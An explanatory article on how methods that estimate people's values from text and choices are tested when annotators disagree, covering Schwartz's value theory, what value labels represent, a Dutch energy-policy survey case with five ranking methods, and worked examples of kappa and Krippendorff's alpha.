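# Evaluating methods that estimate human values when annotations are subjective

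## What value estimation is and whose judgement a value label records

Value estimation means inferring which values people express, or how they rank them, from what they write and choose. A value here is a broad goal or standard, such as security or self-determination, that a person uses to justify choices. Policy-makers who consult thousands of citizens and people who design social-media feeds would like to know the values behind what people write, but there is too much text to read by hand, so researchers write programs to estimate them. They usually test a program by comparing its output with labels from annotators, who read the same texts and mark the values they see. Annotators often disagree, so it is unclear what the program should match.

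One such disagreement comes from ValueEval'23, a 2023 competition in which research teams built programs to find the values behind arguments. One argument for a multi-party political system was that it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator labelled this with universalism, roughly a concern for the welfare of everyone, and another with achievement and personal security. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) suggests reasons for each choice, though these are the researchers' interpretation. The first annotator may have thought that a multi-party system could give all people equal opportunities, and the second that it could deal with problems more effectively and so make citizens safer. Whether either annotator made a mistake depends on what the label was for.

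### Schwartz's circle of values

Universalism, achievement and security are values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which most of this research uses. He defined basic values as "trans-situational goals" that differ in importance and guide how people or groups live. Schwartz (2022) adds several features that matter for measuring them. Values apply across actions and situations, which distinguishes them from attitudes and norms. Each person ranks them by importance, and this ranking guides choices because almost any choice serves some values at the expense of others. People are also rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and tend to notice them only when two that they cherish conflict.

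The original theory has ten values, which fall into four larger groups.

| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
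| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
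| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, while opposite values tend to conflict when someone tries to pursue both in a single act. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people's interests).

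Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. They split security, for instance, into personal and societal security. One practical reason was that an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany had found that people who prized societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while personal security did not predict that view. An annotator who writes "security" without saying which kind therefore combines two values that can predict different attitudes.

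Schwartz has described the values from the beginning as a continuum, like the circle of colours, and called his own division of it arbitrary. Whether there are ten values or 19 therefore depends on how the continuum is divided. Schwartz and colleagues explain that the boundaries are fuzzy, so a questionnaire item written for one value often picks up some of its neighbour too. Two annotators who choose adjacent values for a text may therefore see much the same motive but draw the boundary in different places. This does not explain the multi-party case very well, because universalism and achievement belong to opposed groups. Those two annotators seem to have read the argument differently.

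The main alternative is Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral intuitions under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its best-known use is to explain why liberals and conservatives judge the same act differently. It also has its own annotated collections of text, which *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) counts as part of the same effort to detect values and morality in writing. But it is narrower because it is a theory of moral judgement. For example, wanting a cheaper electricity bill is a reason that would be hard to file under any of the five foundations. The choice of list therefore limits what an annotator can report.

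### From a text to a person to a population

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide value inference into three steps. Identification determines which values are relevant in a given context. Estimation determines how each person ranks those values. Aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group. This last step involves an ethical choice, because the combined ranking can stay close to the majority or minimize its distance from the person whose ranking it fits worst.

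Errors can occur at any of these steps, and the result alone doesn't show which step went wrong. The researchers imagine a woman, Amber, taking part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules, whose estimated value ranking is far from society's. The list of values may have left out what she cares about. The program may have inferred the wrong values from her comments and votes. Or she may dispute that she differs from everyone else, in which case the aggregation needs checking. A test of value estimation covers only the second kind of error, and it has to take the list of values as given.

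Value estimation covers two tasks that people often confuse. One is detecting values in a text, such as whether a sentence appeals to tradition. The other is ranking a person's values, such as whether tradition matters more to her than security does. Her value preferences are an ordering of a given set of values by their importance to her. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) use detection to produce a ranking. They detect values in the reasons people give for their choices, then combine these values with the choices to rank each person's values. They tried the method on a Dutch survey about energy policy. Choices alone are not enough because, in their example, someone who installed solar panels may have done it for sustainability, for economic efficiency, for both or for neither.

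Inferring a person's values from text is risky because people may leave a value unmentioned for different reasons. A citizen who never mentions tradition may be indifferent to it, or the subject may not have come up. *Value Faces* (2026), in which language models rate people's values from their conversations, uses a score of 1 for a person who does not demonstrate the value and −1 for a conversation with no evidence either way. Many detection datasets do not make this distinction. Mentions of a value can also be negative. Liscio and colleagues' annotators marked a value only where it supported the choice, so they did not label arguments that a policy would damage a value.

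*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ substantially in how they rank values, but that the average rankings of most societies are similar. A program that gave everyone the average ranking could therefore do fairly well on group totals without detecting any differences between individuals.

### Four things a label may stand for

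A value label on a text can represent the author's own values, one reader's perception, the spread of perceptions in a group, or the result of applying a fixed coding standard. These can differ even for a short, ordinary sentence, such as this invented one from a citizen explaining why she supports a subsidy for solar panels: "Our street could make its own power, and nobody would have to dread the winter bill."

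If the label is meant to give **the author's own values**, it is a claim about her, and she is best placed to show that it is wrong. Asked directly, she might say that she cares most about the climate (universalism, in Schwartz's terms) and mentioned the bills because she thought her neighbours would listen to that. No reader could have learned this from the sentence. Her answer is a first-person label, in which someone reports their own values or their own reading, while an outsider's label for her text is a third-party label.

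Direct evidence on how well outsiders' labels match authors' own reports comes mostly from research on emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 American social-media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions in them, then had six strangers label each post. Agreement between strangers and authors, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is complete agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45 for individual emotions. Strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than those who didn't, and language models did better than both groups, though still not well. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' labels. The models predicted how pleasant speakers said they felt only moderately well, and could not predict how agitated or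 calm they said they felt. Predictions of pleasantness were much better when the material was personally significant to the speaker.

These figures do not carry over to values. An emotion is a passing state, while a value should show up repeatedly in what a person writes, which gives an outsider more evidence. The finding about personal significance might be encouraging for value estimation, since people often argue about things that matter to them. But both fields share the same basic difficulty, which is that the annotator has only the text, while its author also knows the reasons behind it.

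The author's own account is the strongest evidence of her values, but it is not the only evidence, and it too can be challenged. If values are as seldom conscious as Schwartz holds, she may not know her own ranking. Liscio and colleagues also warn, in their 2023 framework, that people often give incomplete and hypothetical answers when asked directly about their values. If our citizen ranks the climate first but opposes every climate measure that would require any sacrifice from her, an observer has some reason to doubt her ranking.

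The label could instead record **one reader's perception**. A neighbour reads the sentence, notices "our street" and "nobody", and marks benevolence. The citizen's remark about the climate does not refute that label, because the neighbour made no claim about the citizen's motives. Only the neighbour can show that the label is wrong, by saying it was a slip or by rereading the sentence and marking something else.

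Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, treat values in social-media posts this way. They had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts and found low agreement. In a post reminding readers that not every disability is visible, all the annotators saw concern for other people and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a stranger's appearance, while others saw little humility in it. The researchers consider both readings valid. This makes sense for their purpose, because adjusting a feed to a user's values requires knowing what that user will see in a post, whatever the writer's motive.

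The neighbour's label is both a first-person label of the neighbour's reading and a third-party label of the citizen's text. It records the neighbour's reading well but is a poor guide to the citizen. Much of the trouble in this field arises when researchers collect labels as one of these kinds and use them as the other. Researchers can also ask the neighbour to predict how other people, such as the farmers outside the town, would label the text. This prediction is a vicarious label, and the farmers' own answers can show that it is wrong.

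A label can also describe **the spread of perceptions in a group**. Suppose ten residents of the town each pick the one value they find most prominent, and five choose security, three self-direction and two benevolence. A soft label records these shares as a distribution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A majority label records only the most common choice, security, and omits the fact that half the residents chose a different value.

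A larger or better-drawn sample from the same group can refute a distribution, but the author or a single resident cannot. Somebody therefore has to specify the group. A soft label from ten residents describes the town only if the ten resemble the town. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that such samples are often unrepresentative. American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, are younger and more often white than the country as a whole, and the average of a few annotators' labels can differ greatly from the population's.

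Finally, the label may report what **a fixed coding standard** requires. The ten residents said what they saw, but a coder applies written rules. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has such rules for labelling the values in advice. Comfort or stress relief counts as hedonism only if enjoyment is the main goal, and self-direction requires a real emphasis on independence, not just a choice. Suppose a similar rulebook for the energy debate limited security to threats to safety or stability and excluded saving money. Under that rulebook, the citizen's sentence would express self-direction because of the phrase "its own power", and the residents' majority label would be an error, whatever the citizen privately cares about. Anyone who can read the rulebook can prove a coder wrong, and the people who wrote it decide doubtful cases.

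Written rules reduce disagreement between annotators but don't eliminate it. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators were given definitions and examples of Schwartz's ten values and had to choose one primary value for each text. Two of them labelled each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and they chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts (kappa = 0.58). Some of the disagreement may come from having to choose only one value, since a text can appeal to two about equally. The rules can also change. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* revised its definitions over several rounds of comparison between human annotators and an automated judge, so the rules that later coders must follow already reflect earlier coders' judgements.

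The citizen's sentence has now received universalism, benevolence, a three-way split and self-direction, and nobody has misread it. Agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a label is correct, because a measurement can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result across annotators or occasions, and validity is whether it captures what it is meant to measure. If all ten residents had chosen security, their label would have been perfectly reliable but still wrong about the author. When the target is the spread of residents' judgements, disagreement between them doesn't count against reliability. The measurement is reliable if another ten residents, drawn in the same way, would divide in roughly the same proportions.

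### One correct label or several

Most datasets still end up with a single label per text, and there are decent reasons for this. Some annotators are careless, some misunderstand the task, and some on paid platforms click at random. Collecting several labels and keeping the majority is a cheap way to guard against all of them. On some questions a few people know better, as doctors do about scans, and should have more say than an untrained crowd. A single label is also practical, because a program often has to give one answer, standard training methods require one, and scoring is simple when there is one to compare with.

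Perspectivism is the position that differences between annotators can be informative and that researchers should keep them in training and testing. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, researchers gather opinions from many annotators but still reduce them to one label. In the strong version, they keep all the labels through training and evaluation. The paper acknowledges that there are more annotators to pay, that the methods do not fit standard tools, and that evaluation is harder because there is no single truth to score against.

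Perspectivists start from the view that disagreement among annotators is not always a defect. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons why a question may have no single true answer. The task may be underspecified, so that annotators answer slightly different questions, or reasonable people may understand it fully and still disagree. They also point out that "bias" has two meanings. An annotator far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but not necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the community the text is about and know something the others do not, in which case a majority vote discards the best-informed label. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, describe "ground truth", the field's term for the labels a program has to match, as a product of human consensus, and ask who has the power to decide it. Whoever commissions the labels also writes the instructions,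 and annotators seldom have a way to object.

Some perspectivist arguments are weaker than others. Basile and colleagues observe that disagreement is common even in medicine, and cite a kappa of 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides. This does not show that a tumour has several correct grades, since grading may simply be hard. Agreement can be low because there are many right answers or because there is one that people struggle to find, and disagreement alone cannot show which is the case. Homayounirad and colleagues concede the same about values, where disagreement mixes differences in interpretation with noise.

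Under perspectivism, some labels are still wrong. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, a painting of a bird may reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Someone has to decide which value labels are reasonable too. A resident who marked the solar-panel sentence as hedonism would probably be wrong, but one who marked it as power (the goal of controlling resources) might not be. Fleisig and colleagues complain that researchers mostly leave such limits unstated. Researchers can partly settle the matter beforehand by instructing annotators either to give their own opinion or to follow a rule.

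Much of the dispute is resolved once a dataset's makers specify what the labels describe. If the labels describe how one or more readers interpret a text, the perspectivists are right, and reducing the labels to a majority discards what is being measured. If the labels follow a coding standard, the standard defines the correct answer, and perspectivists have to object instead to the standard and the people who wrote it. Neither side's position fits labels that describe the author's own values. Such labels can be right or wrong, so the range of readers' opinions can't replace a correct answer, but a majority of readers has no special access to that answer either. Universalism and achievement can both be reasonable readings of the multi-party argument, but they may both be wrong about why its author wanted more parties, and adding annotators wouldn't show whether they are.

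## Testing against labels already made by outsiders

The easiest way to test a value-estimation program is to use labels that outsiders have already made, because nobody has to find the people who wrote the texts. The researchers who worked on the Dutch energy survey, on which Liscio and colleagues tried their method, relied on outsiders to label the values in people's answers, judge the value rankings that the researchers' methods produced, and stand in for the participants in a simulated dialogue.

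### The survey and its labels

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted its residents about future energy policy, a process described in *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022). A group of 45 citizens drafted the policy options, the wider public weighed them online, and a citizens' forum turned the outcome into recommendations, which the municipal council approved unanimously. Itten and Mouter estimate that the 1,376 online participants made up about 2% of the inhabitants. Each of them had 100 points to divide among six options.

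| Option | Average points |
|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead and unburdens residents | 29.05 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 |
| 3. The market determines what happens | 9.39 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a small number of places | 15.01 |
| 5. Energy storage for the whole country | 12.96 |
| 6. Becoming a major energy supplier in the Netherlands | 4.71 |

Participants could also write a motivation, a short explanation of their choice, for each option to which they gave points. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 motivations. The other 500 gave only points, so a method that relies on text cannot rank their values.

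*Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (Kaptein, 2020) explains where the value labels came from. Kaptein and three other annotators began without a fixed list and marked whatever looked to them like a value, which produced 589 different labels. They grouped the 121 labels that occurred at least three times into 17 main values, then added one more while annotating further batches. Their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.42, and was highest for knowledge (0.73). According to Kaptein, they disagreed partly because some annotators marked a value when they were about 70% sure of it and others only when they were 90% sure. They may also have read their own values into the texts.

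The later studies used only five of these 18 values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking charge of the energy transition), cooperation, and self-determination (residents making their own decisions about renewable energy). The researchers kept values with at least 250 labels, except for "necessity", which had 431 but was not, in their view, well formulated. The five account for 47% of all labels. A resident who cared most about a discarded value, such as a fair distribution of costs and benefits, would still receive a ranking of the five that were kept.

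Some labels may also not mark a value that supported the participant's choice, although Liscio and colleagues assume that they all do. Kaptein warned that people mention a value either because they appreciate it in a policy or because they think it gets too little attention. Some participants gave an option a few points just so they could comment on it, and these comments were often negative. A complaint that wind turbines spoil the view could then count as evidence that someone supported the turbines for the sake of the landscape.

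### Five ways to rank a participant's values

*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) proposed five methods for turning a participant's points and labelled motivations into a ranking of the five values. Liscio and colleagues later revised and extended this work. Four of the methods use a matrix of ones and zeros showing which values are relevant to each option. The researchers counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option, across all participants, carried its label. The matrix is initially the same for everyone.

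The first method uses **choices alone**. It scores each value by adding up the points the participant gave to the options for which that value is relevant. In Liscio and colleagues' example, a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Option 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points given | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
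| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Nature and landscape, for instance, scores 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70, because it is relevant to every option except the market. The resulting ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination.

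With this matrix, using choices alone is a weak method. As the researchers point out, cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it always ranks first or ties for first. All five values are relevant to options 1 and 2, so points for these options, about half of all the points given, raise every score equally and don't affect the ranking. Someone who gave all 100 points to "residents do it themselves" would get a five-way tie, although 305 of the 391 self-determination labels came from motivations for that option. Self-determination can never rank above nature and landscape, however a participant divides the points. The matrix records only whether at least 20 people connected a value with an option, so 29 people count the same as 305.

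The second method uses **motivations alone**. It counts how many of a participant's motivations mention each value, ranks the values by that count, and ignores the points. On average, this method ranked leadership first, while choices alone ranked it last or tied for last with self-determination. A policy-maker would get nearly opposite advice about leadership from the same residents, depending on the method.

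The other three methods combine both sources and give priority to the text when the two conflict. The researchers justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values a thing is disposed to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a participant's values guided her choice, they should therefore appear in her explanation of it.

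- **Tie-breaking** starts from an existing ranking. If two values tie and the participant mentioned only one of them in her motivations, that one moves ahead.
- **Motivations over choices** looks for cases where a participant explains an option with a value that ranks below others. It assumes that the higher-ranked values were not her reasons for that option, changes their ones to zeros in her copy of the matrix, and recalculates the scores.
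- **Comparison between options** looks for motivations that imply opposite rankings. If she explains option 1 with leadership and option 2 with self-determination, the first suggests that leadership matters more to her and the second that self-determination does. The method removes self-determination from option 1 and leadership from option 2, then recalculates.

The combined method compares options first, then puts motivations over choices, and finally breaks ties. Suppose the participant in the table mentions self-determination in her motivations for options 1 and 2, cost-effectiveness in her motivation for option 3, and no other value. The comparison between options changes nothing, because the matrix does not connect self-determination with option 3. Four values rank above self-determination, so the next step removes them from options 1 and 2, and each of the four loses 30 points. Cost-effectiveness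 now has 70 points, cooperation 50, nature and landscape 40, and both leadership and self-determination 30. The tie-breaker puts self-determination ahead of leadership because she never mentioned leadership.

She wrote about self-determination more than anything else, yet it rose only from fifth place to fourth. The combined method can lower the scores of values she did not mention, but it never adds a connection between a value and an option. If she had explained option 4 with self-determination, that value would have got no points for it, because the matrix has a zero for that pair.

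### Measuring the distance between two rankings

The researchers needed a measure of how far a participant's points and words disagree. They used the Kemeny distance, which compares two rankings pair by pair. For rankings $A$ and $B$ of $n$ values, it is

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|a_{jk}-b_{jk}\right|$$

where $a_{jk}$ is 1 if ranking $A$ puts value $j$ above value $k$, −1 if it puts $j$ below $k$, and 0 if they tie, with $b_{jk}$ defined in the same way for $B$. The double sum counts every pair twice, and the half corrects for this. A pair therefore adds 0 if both rankings treat it alike, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 2 if they put the values in opposite orders. Five values form ten pairs, so the greatest possible distance is 20.

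For the same participant, motivations alone would put self-determination first and cost-effectiveness second, with cooperation, nature and leadership tied. Choices alone put self-determination last. The two rankings reverse all four pairs that include self-determination, which adds 8. Both put cost-effectiveness above cooperation, nature and leadership, which adds nothing. The three pairs among those last three values each add 1, because choices alone rank them and motivations alone leave them tied, so the total is 11.

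Of these 11, 3 come only from ties, where she said nothing to contradict her points. Ties alone can also produce a large distance. If a participant's motivations mention none of the five values, the text gives a five-way tie, which is at distance 10 from any ranking without ties. By this measure, that participant looks almost as inconsistent as someone who put her lowest-ranked value first in her explanations.

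### Two evaluators judge the rankings

To test the five methods, Siebert and colleagues recruited two evaluators who knew about values and this survey. The evaluators read each participant's points and motivations without seeing the estimated rankings, then compared up to four pairs of values for that participant. For each pair, they could say which value mattered more to the participant, that both mattered equally, or that they did not know.

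The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 remained after the researchers dropped the "I do not know" answers. Both evaluators judged the same pair for the same participant in 269 cases, and they agreed in 122 of these, or 45% (kappa = 0.247). The researchers based their main result on those 122 to reduce the effect of individual biases. On this subset, according to Liscio and colleagues, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Motivations alone did almost as well as the combined method, while the comparison between options, used by itself, did slightly worse than choices alone.

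The combined method matched 2.64 times as many answers as the method based on choices alone. This ratio does not give either method's accuracy, but there were only 122 answers to match, so the method based on choices matched at most 46 of them, or 38%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would match about a third. The ratio is therefore high partly because the method based on choices did poorly.

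The ratio is also sensitive to details of the method. Siebert and colleagues originally reported a ratio of 3.31 from the same counts of evaluators' answers. The matrices in the two papers differ in one cell. The earlier matrix marks cooperation as relevant to option 4, although only 17 motivations connected them and the threshold was 20. In the worked example, this cell would raise cooperation from 80 to 100, equal to cost-effectiveness. Liscio and colleagues do not explain why the ratio changed, and the cell may not be the only cause. The combined method did much better than choices alone in both versions, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

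The researchers drew the pairs from rankings on which the methods diverged, which probably increased the ratio too. This saves effort, since pairs on which all methods agree cannot show which method is better, but it exaggerates the difference between the methods. Suppose two methods give the same answer for 80 pairs out of 100, and evaluators confirm 60 of those answers. On the other 20 pairs, evaluators side with one method 15 times and with the other 5 times. The better method is right three times as often on the disputed pairs, but on all 100 pairs it is right 75 times and the other method 65 times. A policy-maker who wants to know how often an estimated ranking is right needs results from a random sample of pairs.

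Keeping only the agreed answers also limits the result. The evaluators could not decide in 281 of the 1,047 comparisons, and they disagreed in more than half of those they shared. The 122 that remained are probably the easy ones, in which a participant had made her priorities plain. If she wrote about money three times and never about the landscape, two attentive readers will agree about her priorities, and a program that counts mentions will reach the same answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about participants who wrote briefly or ambiguously, for whom an estimate would be most useful.

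The filter is defensible because an answer that a second evaluator rejects is a poor standard for a program. No method can match both evaluators where they disagree, so even a perfect method could have matched them only 73% of the time on average across all 269 shared comparisons, compared with 100% on those where they agreed. But agreement between two people with similar training does not remove the biases they share. The same text-based methods also did best when the researchers used each evaluator's answers separately, so their lead does not depend on the filter, although its size may.

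A more serious problem is that the evaluators read the same motivations that the text-based methods used. A participant might choose the options she thought cheapest but write about the landscape because it sounded less selfish. A method that used only her choices would correctly rank cost-effectiveness first, while one that used only her motivations would rank the landscape first. Both evaluators would probably agree with the second method, so the test would count the correct answer as an error. The test also cannot check Scheffler's premise that people's reasons reveal their values, because evaluators who rely on those reasons already assume it.

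The researchers stated a more modest aim of finding out how closely the methods resemble human judgement. They expected rankings that match people's intuitions to be useful feedback for participants. The test supports the limited claim that a program using the motivations comes closer to an informed reader's conclusions than one using only the points.

### Stored labels in place of participants

Liscio and colleagues also wanted software agents to question participants whose points and motivations conflict. The program may have misread a participant's motivation, in which case she can correct the error. Or she may really be inconsistent, perhaps because she connects an option with different values than the researchers do, or because she does not act on her values. She could then reconsider her points or explain herself further.

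Participants have limited patience, so the researchers proposed starting with the people whose answers would be most informative. Their strategy picks the people with the largest Kemeny distance between the ranking from their choices alone and the ranking from their motivations alone. This is a form of active learning, in which a program selects the examples for people to label next.

The survey was already over, so the researchers simulated the conversations. When the strategy selected a participant, they used the labels that the four annotators had given her motivations as her reply. They trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, on these labels to recognise the five values in text. Training started with the motivations of 10% of the available participants, and each round added another 39 people, or 5%. The researchers compared their strategy with picking 39 participants at random and with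 picking the 145 motivations about which the model was least certain. They repeated the procedure ten times, with different parts of the data held back for testing.

No strategy was clearly better than the others. With all three, the model came close to its best F1 score, 0.64, after training on about 30% of the motivations. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels. After training on about 15% of the motivations, selecting by uncertainty gave slightly worse value rankings than the other two strategies, but the researchers considered the difference too small to support a conclusion.

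They suggest two explanations. First, the accuracy of the value rankings depended mostly on how well the model labelled the motivations, and all three strategies improved the labelling at about the same rate. Second, the Kemeny distance may have been a poor way to choose whom to ask. It tended to select people who had written few motivations, because their text-based rankings consisted mostly of ties. These people gave the model little text to learn from, and their distances were often large more because they had written little than because their rankings conflicted.

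The simulation itself may have hidden a difference between the strategies. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) examine why such strategies often fail to beat random selection when researchers test them on finished datasets. The makers of these datasets often discard examples on which annotators disagree, and the remaining examples may be so uniform that a program learns about the same amount from any selection. A strategy that looks for difficult examples may also keep choosing texts with wrong labels. A team working with real annotators could notice and remove these, but a simulation usually keeps them. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, because their strategy seeks out the most inconsistent participants, who may be atypical or careless.

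Simulation can also make a strategy look better than it is. Researchers who already have all the labels can start with a conveniently balanced sample, and datasets from a single period do not show how opinions change. Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations are more likely to underestimate active learning than to overestimate it. Their hypothesis is plausible for the Dutch survey, where everyone wrote about the same six options in the same two months. A live test might therefore have found an advantage, but the simulated test gives no evidence of one.

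Stored labels also cannot replace the conversations, in which a participant might explain that she had meant something else or change her points. A stored label only records what the annotators thought she meant, and they often disagreed with each other. Even with the annotators' labels, the rankings from points and from motivations were on average 8.0 apart. The language model's mistakes cannot explain that gap, because these rankings did not use its labels. Only the participants could say whether the gap came from the annotators' readings, the matrix or their own inconsistency.

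The standard for the value rankings was even further from the participants. The researchers compared each round's rankings with those that the combined method produced from a fully trained model's labels. A strategy therefore scored well if it quickly approached the results of a model that imitated annotators' interpretations of the participants. The fully trained model's rankings were on average 1.88 from those based directly on the annotators' labels, so using the model's labels added only a modest error, but it is unknown how much error the annotators introduced.

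### What the researchers concede, and what fixed labels do well

Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that using third-party labels on a finished survey limits the validity of their results, because labelling and evaluating values are both subjective. They suggest asking annotators for vicarious labels, recruiting a more diverse group of annotators, or consulting the participants themselves, which they consider the most effective solution.

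Fixed labels can nevertheless be reused in ways that live participants cannot. Kaptein estimated that labelling the whole survey would take one annotator about 65 hours. Once the labels existed, researchers could use them to compare five methods of ranking values, three language models and three strategies for selecting participants. Testing the strategies on real people would have required a separate group for each, because someone who has already corrected a program's reading of her text cannot answer the same question afresh. Liscio and colleagues have published their code for the ranking methods and the simulated selection of participants, so others can add a new method and compare it under the same conditions.

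Comparisons between methods are most reliable when errors in the labels affect all the methods equally. The three selection strategies all learned from the same labels, so a difference between them would have been fairly easy to interpret. Comparing methods that use choices with methods that use motivations is less fair, because evaluators who read the motivations are likely to favour methods that use them too.

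Reusing the same answers can also bias the comparison between methods. Liscio and colleagues tried the steps of the combined method in two orders and kept the one that gave consistently better results. If they judged this by the same evaluators' answers that they used for the final test, as seems likely, the combined method had a small advantage over methods they had not adjusted in this way. Motivations alone performed almost as well, so even a small advantage could decide which method came first. A new set of comparisons, not used to choose the order, would show whether adding the points to the text improves the estimates at all.

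## Measuring agreement and separating error from real difference

The two evaluators in the Dutch energy survey agreed on fewer than half of the comparisons they both judged. Two people answering at random would also sometimes match, so researchers usually report chance-corrected agreement, which discounts the matches expected from how often annotators choose each answer. Researchers can't tell from this score why people disagreed, so they need other checks, some of which they have to plan before the labelling starts.

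### Agreement beyond chance

For two annotators, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. To find $p_e$, we multiply the rates at which the two annotators use each possible answer, then add up the products. Kappa is negative if the annotators agree less often than they would by chance.

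In the energy survey, $p_o$ was 122/269, or 0.4535, and kappa was 0.247. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.4535-0.247}{1-0.247}\approx 0.27$$

Chance would therefore produce agreement on about 27% of the comparisons. The evaluators' agreement exceeded this by 18 percentage points, out of a possible 73.

If the researchers calculated kappa over the three possible answers (the first value, the second, or a tie), a chance agreement of 0.27 means that the two evaluators differed in how often they gave each answer. Had their rates matched, chance agreement would have been at least a third. Suppose one evaluator called the values equal in 20% of comparisons and the other in 60%, and each split the rest evenly between the two values. Chance agreement would then be 0.28, and they could agree on at most 60% of comparisons, even if they never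 ranked two values in opposite orders. These rates are invented, but some of the real disagreement may also be about when to call a tie. A table of one evaluator's answers against the other's would show whether it is.

### Many annotators and missing labels

Few annotators have time to read thousands of texts, so most datasets have many annotators who each label a part. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some labels are missing. Alpha compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

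$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose three annotators say whether four texts express security, and two labels are missing.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | yes | yes | – |
| Text 2 | yes | no | no |
| Text 3 | – | no | no |
| Text 4 | no | no | no |

Only text 2 has any disagreement. Two of its three pairs of labels differ, and it has three of the ten labels, so $D_o$ is 3/10 × 2/3 = 0.2. $D_e$ is the probability that two of the ten labels, drawn at random regardless of text, differ. With three yeses and seven noes, this is (2 × 3 × 7)/(10 × 9), or 0.467. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.467 = 0.57. A text with a single label would be excluded from the calculation, because there is nothing to compare the label with.

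Agreement depends on the question annotators are asked, as well as on the texts and the annotators themselves. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of moral judgements about "canceling", found an average alpha of 0.501 for stance labels but only 0.222 for acceptability labels.

### Why rare values can have a low kappa

Most values appear in few texts. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset behind the ValueEval'23 competition, in which 24% of arguments have the label "be just" and only 1.3% have "be humble". If two annotators read 1,000 arguments and disagree on 20 of them about a common value, and on 20 about a rare one, their raw agreement is 98% for both values.

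| | Common value | Rare value |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments each annotator marks | 250 | 20 |
| Arguments both mark | 240 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 62.5% | 96.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Raw agreement is the same, but kappa is much lower for the rare value because two people who almost always answer "no" will almost always agree by chance.

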